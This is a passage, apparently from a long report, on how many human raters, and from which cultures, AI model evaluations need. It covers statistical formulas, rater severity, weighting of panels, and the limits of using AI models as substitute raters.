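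Lee applied the formula to Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares AI models. For half of the model pairs with at least 200 judgements, about 26 judgements would be enough to detect the difference, but 17.6% of the pairs had win rates within ten points of 50%. In comparisons of AI-generated code, 41% of pairs were that close. Close contests are probably even more common among pairs with fewer judgements, because people tend to keep testing pairs that show a clear difference.

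Concentrating judgements on certain kinds of prompt rarely helped, because in most of Lee's data the models differed slightly on all kinds. It can help when two models differ on only a few kinds, since a small first round can identify them and raters can then focus on those.

Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements to estimate the win rate, but the estimate will be rough. If one model wins 56% of 50 judgements, its true win rate could be from about 42% to 70%. A pilot of this size can rule out a huge advantage, but it can't precisely determine how many judgements the full study needs.

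The formula also leaves out ties and assumes that judgements are independent. If each person gives 20 judgements and any two from the same person correlate at 0.1, the evaluator needs 2.9 times as many judgements. For a 56% win rate, that means about 2,100 judgements instead of 730, from roughly 106 people.

When a verdict depends on a pass mark, rater severity also matters. *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) gives an invented writing test with three topics and two raters, for which G is 0.74 and Φ is 0.68. The standard error of a student's score is 0.35, so a student whose universe score is 0.35 above the pass mark has about a 16% chance of failing. Using more than three raters would hardly reduce the error. Increasing the number of topics to ten would lower it to 0.24, while increasing the number of raters to ten instead would lower it only to 0.28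 and require 50% more readings than the ten-topic design.

Raters are a larger source of error in ratings of offensive language than in Brennan's test. If rater severity has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, as in D3CODE, an evaluator needs 16 raters to reduce its effect on an average score to 0.2 points, and 64 to reduce it to 0.1. Having the same few raters read more replies does not reduce this effect, so it is better to give many raters a small share each.

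Differences between countries also limit how dependable a verdict can be. Country and region explained less than 4% of the variance in D3CODE, which allows a standard deviation of up to 0.3 of a point between countries. A panel from a single country could differ from the world average by that much, however many people it includes.

### Estimating differences between cultures

The usual sample sizes in cross-cultural research are not always suited to comparing cultures. *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* aimed for about 80 people per country. In simulations of 250 studies for each possible sample size, this was the smallest that gave an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the prompt. That target is meant to give a clear result within each country, but is of little help in determining whether two countries differ.

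For a gap between the average ratings of two cultures, the standard calculation for an 80% chance of detection is

raters per culture = 15.7 × (variance between raters) ÷ gap²

If raters differ in severity as much as they do in D3CODE, the variance is 0.64. Detecting a gap of half a point between cultures then requires about 40 raters per culture, a gap of 0.3 about 110, and a gap of 0.2 about 250. These figures assume that everyone rates the same items, and enough of them for random rating errors to average out. The typical gap between two countries in D3CODE is at most about 0.3 of a point, so panels of 20 or 30 people per country would miss most gaps of ordinary size.

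Showing that two cultures disagree about a single reply is just as hard. If 60% of people in one culture object to the reply and 40% in the other do, an evaluator needs about 94 raters from each to detect the difference. CREHate has five raters per country for each post, which is enough to study patterns across many posts but not to show that two countries disagree about a particular one.

Measuring how much cultures vary requires more cultures, not just more people. Bryan and Jenkins (2015), in *Multilevel Modelling of Country Effects*, examined surveys with thousands of people in each of a few countries. They found that estimates of the variance between countries were imprecise and tended to be too low, often substantially so for yes-or-no answers, the form that many safety ratings take. The minimums that textbooks recommend range from 10 to 50 groups.

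Even if researchers chose five countries at random and measured each country's average perfectly, the 95% interval for the variance between countries would run from about a third of the estimate to eight times the estimate. With 21 countries, as in D3CODE, it would run from 0.6 to 2.1 times the estimate. An evaluation of many AI models could estimate σ²pc somewhat more precisely, since each model adds evidence about how cultures differ, but models trained in similar ways would add less.

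This uncertainty carries over into the D study. If the true σ²pc could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.18, rather than exactly 0.06, then G for 20 raters from one culture could be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.80. For 20 raters spread over five cultures, the range is 0.76 to 0.86. Recruiting from several cultures therefore protects the evaluator against a bad estimate of σ²pc as well as against the cultural differences themselves. An estimate that is too low makes culture look unimportant and encourages evaluators to recruit from too few cultures.

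The severity figures here come from people rating social-media comments. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) points out that dependability is specific to a design and a population, so a pilot with the actual rubric and rater pool would be a better guide.

### What to increase first

The figures in the table assume independent raters, and those based on D3CODE or on the invented components are only rough guides.

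| Purpose | What to increase first | Approximate numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking AI models | Cultures, if the ranking is for more than one; then prompts, with the same rater scoring every model's answer to a prompt | With the invented components, 5 raters from five cultures do better than 200 from one. In paired comparisons, 263 judgements for a 60% win rate and 1,050 for 55% |
| Passing a threshold | Different raters, each with a small share of the items | 16 raters to bring the error from severity down to 0.2 of a point on a five-point scale, 64 for 0.1 |
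| Judging one response | Raters of that response | 5 if opinion divides 80 to 20, about 65 if it divides 60 to 40 |
| Describing disagreement | Raters per item | About 20 for patterns across a dataset, about 100 to know the split on one item to within 10 points |
| Comparing cultures | Raters per culture for a gap between two named cultures; number of cultures for the variance between cultures in general | About 110 raters per culture for a gap of 0.3 of a point; at least 10 to 50 cultures for the variance |

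## Choosing the rater pool

A panel can represent only the pool its raters come from, however large the panel is. The more verdicts change when different people rate, the more carefully evaluators need to choose the pool.

### Whether a different pool changes the verdict

Rastogi and colleagues simulated changing the raters for the 1,000 AI-generated images in DIVE. They put one demographic group, such as women, in one pool and everyone else in another. For each image, they drew five ratings from each pool and counted the pool as calling the image unsafe if its average score exceeded a threshold. They repeated this 100 times and counted the images that one pool called unsafe and the other called safe in at least half of the repetitions.

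In each category of harm (bias, explicit content and violence), women flagged 9 to 14 images that men passed, along with most of the images that men flagged. The South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 bias images that everyone else passed, or 5 to 6% of the 450 images in that category. White raters instead passed 17 bias images that the others flagged.

The counts by ethnicity are less certain than they may seem from 100 repetitions, because each image had only about six ratings from any one ethnic group. Every draw of five used nearly the same people, and six others might have judged differently. But chance should affect all the groups about equally, so it does not easily explain why White raters differed from the rest in the opposite direction. Rastogi and colleagues chose images that had divided earlier raters, so a new pool would probably change fewer verdicts on ordinary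 images.

A different rater pool may change some verdicts on single items but still rank AI models in the same order. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, tested this with HUMAINE, a comparison of 28 AI models by 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant chatted with two unnamed models at once, sending every message to both, and then chose the better one. The researchers recruited from 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation.

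Raters' age affected the rankings most. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall and among older people in both countries, so the choice of pool affected its rank less than the ranks of the models below it.

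Some of these shifts are due to chance, because many of the lower-ranked models had almost equal scores. But the 22 groups were similar in size, so chance does not explain why the ranking changed about twice as much with age as with ethnicity.

HUMAINE provides much less evidence about safety. Participants declared a tie in 65% of comparisons on "trust, ethics and safety", compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner. They chose their own topics, and most were looking for information, so few conversations would have tested a model's safety. Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and would benefit if developers wanted larger and more varied panels.

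### Ways to build a pool

| Pool | Cost | Whom it represents | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convenience crowd | Lowest | Whoever is active on one platform that week | Nobody knows which groups are missing |
| Quotas by demographic group | Moderate, since rare combinations take longer to fill | Chosen age, gender and ethnic groups, usually in one country | People within a group differ widely, and other countries are absent |
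| Strata by country or value quadrant | High, with separate recruitment and often translation | Online workers from several cultures | Online workers may be unlike their compatriots |
| Selection by measured values | A questionnaire for everyone, including people who are then turned away | A range of moral outlooks | Measured values predict ratings only weakly |
| Experts | Highest hourly pay, and few are available | A profession's standards or a developer's policy | They may share blind spots, or disagree as the three psychiatrists did |
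| People affected by the use | Slow recruitment, for example through clinics or schools | Those whom a bad answer could hurt | Numbers are small, and other users may see things differently |

Quotas are affordable for a large developer. Rastogi and colleagues recruited 23 to 25 people for each of 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, and paid each person $22.50. That comes to about $16,000, or 45 cents for each image a person rated. HUMAINE paid £9 an hour for sessions that typically lasted 15 minutes, which comes to more than £50,000 across all participants.

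Saakyan and colleagues advise developers to recruit by cultural quadrant as well as by age, gender and ethnicity. None of the eight datasets they reviewed did all of this. Crossing DIVE's 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity with the four quadrants would give 120 combinations and quadruple the payments to raters. Replacing DIVE's five ethnic groups with the quadrants would give only 24 combinations and make the payments slightly lower than DIVE's, although recruiting in more countries would add other costs.

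Those other costs can be large, even for one language. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) tests whether AI models' replies suit Arabic speakers. It reports that three native speakers, typically from different regions, rated each of 9,738 replies, which took about 2,000 hours. At HUMAINE's rate of pay, that would cost £18,000. *CultureConverse* (2026), a similar project for East and Southeast Asia, needed 42 raters matched to their regions to score 1,250 dialogues three times each.

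Experts can be stricter or more lenient than the public. In DICES, specialists rated many conversations unsafe that most ordinary raters had passed. In DIVE, however, raters trained in a safety policy missed many bias-related images that the diverse crowd found harmful, though they missed fewer of the explicit and violent ones. Rastogi and colleagues did not know the trained raters' demographics, so they could not tell whether training or background caused the difference.

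Selecting raters by their values is more direct than selecting them by demographic group, which only approximates those values. But in D3CODE, moral values only weakly predicted offensiveness ratings. Evaluators would also find it hard to decide how many people with each moral outlook to include, whereas for age and gender they can use census figures.

### Finding people who represent their country

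An evaluator who recruits by country must decide which country each rater counts towards. Saakyan and colleagues prefer country of birth or longest residence to nationality, which makes sense for someone who grows up in Lagos, moves to London at 30 and becomes a British citizen at 36. This person may count as British by nationality, even though they learned in Nigeria what counts as offensive. Country of longest residence also correctly classifies someone who emigrated as a baby, whom country of birth would misclassify.

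Kirk and colleagues tried to avoid expatriates in PRISM by admitting only people whose Prolific profiles gave the same country for birth and residence. In the researchers' own survey, however, 12% of participants gave different countries of birth and residence. The team opened a separate study in every country with at least one eligible worker, but some countries had too few people to balance men and women without endangering participants' privacy.

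Even raters born and raised in a country may not resemble its population. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a framework for documenting who labels datasets, reports that more than 60% of crowdworkers in the United States are women, while in most of the world crowdworkers are disproportionately men. Comparing American raters with raters elsewhere therefore partly means comparing women with men. Since women gave the DIVE images somewhat higher harm scores, this imbalance alone could make Americans look stricter.

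Education can cause the same problem. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how AI models respond to factual errors, recruited Prolific participants in several languages and found that education levels tended to differ between the language pools. The researchers tried to balance the samples but could not find enough Chinese participants. Many Prolific workers have also rated AI systems before and have a financial reason to pay attention, so they may notice problems that an ordinary user would miss.

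### Weighting the answers

Weighting corrects for a panel whose groups are not in proportion to the population. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the panel. If 100 people judge a chatbot's joke and young people are overrepresented among them, each young person's judgment gets a weight below 1.

| Age group | Share of panel | Share of population | Weight | Share who object |
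|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 70% | 30% | 0.43 | 20% |
| 35 and over | 30% | 70% | 2.33 | 60% |

The share of the panel that objects is 32% without weights (0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 60%) and 48% with them (0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 60%). If the developer withdraws any joke to which more than 40% of people object, it would keep this joke without weighting and withdraw it with weighting.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because it now depends heavily on 30 people. A standard approximation gives the number of equally weighted people who would be as informative:

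effective panel size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights

The effective sample size here is 10,000 ÷ 176, or about 57 people. If the panel had included only three people aged 35 or over, each would have counted as about 23 people, and one unusual person could have decided the result.

Petrova and colleagues used a statistical model of rankings to estimate how far each group's preferences departed from the average, then weighted the groups by their population shares in the American and British censuses. A developer with users worldwide would first have to choose whether to weight groups by their share of the population or of the product's users.

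Weighting works only on traits the evaluator has recorded, and only if the panel members in a group resemble the rest of that group. For example, people over 55 who do paid tasks online are probably more comfortable with technology than most people their age. Giving them more weight corrects the panel's age profile but increases the influence of this unusual group. Weighting also can't represent the opinions of a group with no members on the panel.

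### AI models as substitutes for missing raters

A developer with no raters from a country could ask an AI model to answer as people there would. Saakyan and colleagues tested this with 7,119 conversations and comments from DICES-990, CREHate and D3CODE. The models had to predict whether most people in each cultural quadrant would call an item unsafe. The researchers trained two fairly small models, DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B, on part of the data, and prompted two others, Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano.

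They scored the predictions with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of "unsafe" predictions that are correct with the share of unsafe items that the model labels as unsafe. On DICES-990 and CREHate, all four models scored higher than a rule that always answers "unsafe". They did not consistently beat that rule on D3CODE, the only one of the three datasets with ratings from all four quadrants. The models performed worst on the secular, survival quadrant and the traditional, self-expression quadrant, which also have the fewest human raters across the existing datasets.

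Larger and newer models might do better, but other studies from 2026 suggest that describing a rater to a model often brings out a stereotype. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) compared 23 open-weight models with human raters of comments, emails and tweets. Without a description of a rater, the models' answers were closest to those of White and college-educated people. Telling chatbot-style models to answer as a Black rater made most of them give answers less like those of actual Black raters, especially on offensiveness.

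The instructions shifted the models' scores in a plausible direction but too far. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters gave offensiveness scores 0.052 above the average, while telling the chatbot-style models to answer as a Black person raised their scores by 0.080. Women's scores were only 0.003 above the average, but telling the models to answer as a woman raised their scores by 0.039. The real differences between raters may be even smaller, because Maurer and colleagues found no clear effect of any demographic trait by itself in these offensiveness ratings.

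Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, had two small models answer 42 survey questions as people from 30 European countries. When the models were given only a person's age and gender, their averages for each country were unrelated to the real ones, with a typical correlation of −0.03. Adding the country's name raised this to 0.52. Further details, such as education or politics, brought no consistent improvement, and the models could hardly predict individual answers. Averaging the real answers from neighbouring countries gave better estimates of a country's average answers than either model did. An evaluator with raters in Spain and France but none in Portugal might therefore do better to average the two panels than to ask a model to answer as Portuguese people would.

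*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), a November study using Eurobarometer questions about AI, is somewhat more favourable. Several models put age and education groups in roughly the right order, and some reproduced meaningful differences between countries. A model that ordered the groups correctly could still be wrong about how many people held a view. It might help rank items by how controversial they are, but comparing its answers with a pass mark would be unsafe.

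In the broadest test, *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (August 2026) gave 37 models the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees and had each model complete the employees' questionnaires about work. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how well its answers reproduced the patterns in the answers of all 263 surveyed employees. The best model scored 0.81. A simple statistical method that used only the other 163 employees' answers scored 0.82, and the 100 employees' real answers scored 0.89.

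The statistical method had an advantage because it used real people's answers, while the models were given only profiles. But an evaluator who has no human answers cannot know which model to trust, and the models' scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.81. The artificial answers were also too uniform. A typical model used a narrower part of the scale than a real employee did, and a simple classifier could almost always distinguish artificial answers from real ones. The questions concerned attitudes to work, so the scores may not apply to safety ratings.

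### When an AI estimate is better than a few people

AI models are better suited to estimating how a group would respond than to imitating individuals. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic, then compared the answers with ratings from at least 50 members of each group. For women, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's ratings.

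That standard is modest because such small panels are imprecise, but many evaluations use no more people than that. The model's advantage disappears as the panel grows, because adding people reduces the error in their average, while asking the same model again hardly changes its answer.

The models' errors were larger for smaller or more specific groups, such as college-educated Black women compared with all college-educated people. People were also better than most models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. Developers are most likely to lack raters in these situations. Amin and colleagues add that some high-stakes decisions require the participation of the people they affect, no matter how accurately a model could predict their answers.

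### Why several AI models count as few raters

Adding more AI models does not make up for missing people, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence followed from another. Each of the 1,000 sentence pairs already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it departed from the majority. The errors of two models had an average correlation of 0.391, so

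effective votes = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

With this correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On a task closer to alignment evaluation, choosing the better of two AI replies, the nine models were equivalent to 1.99 independent votes.

By the same measure, ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. The human figure is also below ten because many people depart from the majority on the same debatable items, so ambiguity partly explains the models' low figure. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a slightly higher figure for a different set of models, where ten models were worth 3.5 independent ones.

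AI models also agree with one another on questions that divide people. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 2,000 dilemmas in which a user asks for advice, and had ten people choose between two courses of action in each. Where people split about evenly, ten models from different families still agreed at least 83% of the time on average. Ratings from a panel of such models would therefore show a consensus that does not exist among people.

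A mixed panel of people and AI models can also apply different standards in different languages. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), AI raters were more lenient in languages with less training data. With the same pass mark in all 23 languages, their acceptance rates differed by up to 43 percentage points. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic generally got the most lenient scores, and English, Italian and French the strictest. A developer that used people for English and AI for Hindi could therefore approve Hindi replies that Hindi speakers would reject.

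### Using AI to choose what people rate

AI models may be more useful for deciding which items need a culturally varied panel. Saakyan and colleagues call an item culturally sensitive if people in exactly one quadrant would probably judge it unsafe. Roughly one item in ten met this definition in most of the datasets they examined. They trained DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B to distinguish culturally sensitive items in D3CODE from items that every quadrant considered safe. Gemma reached an F1 of 0.72 and DeBERTa 0.71.

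These scores are only a little better than guessing. Half of the test items were sensitive, so labeling every item sensitive would have scored 0.67. Gemma's advantage over the baseline was statistically significant, but only narrowly, and DeBERTa's was not.

A weak classifier can still save money by reducing the number of comments sent to an expensive panel. Suppose it finds 72% of sensitive items and wrongly flags 28% of safe ones, which is one way to reach an F1 of 0.72. If 100 of 1,000 comments were sensitive, it would flag 324, including 72 of the sensitive ones. The developer could send the panel those 324, plus a random sample of the rest to see what the classifier missed. The classifier needs human ratings from several cultures for training, and it may work less well on new kinds of material.

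*Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a safety benchmark covering several cultures and languages, takes its reference ratings from local raters. The researchers adjust an AI rater to match these ratings more closely, and human experts review the items on which AI models disagree. This saves human effort, but the experts never see items that all the models misjudge in the same way, and shared errors are common.

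*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) proposes using human ratings to correct the AI ratings for each demographic group, and recruiting more people from the groups whose opinions the AI predicts worst. The method does not depend on disagreement between models. It spends money where human answers add most, but it also means that people from marginalised groups, whom AI models often misrepresent, do a larger share of the rating, including reading abuse aimed at them.
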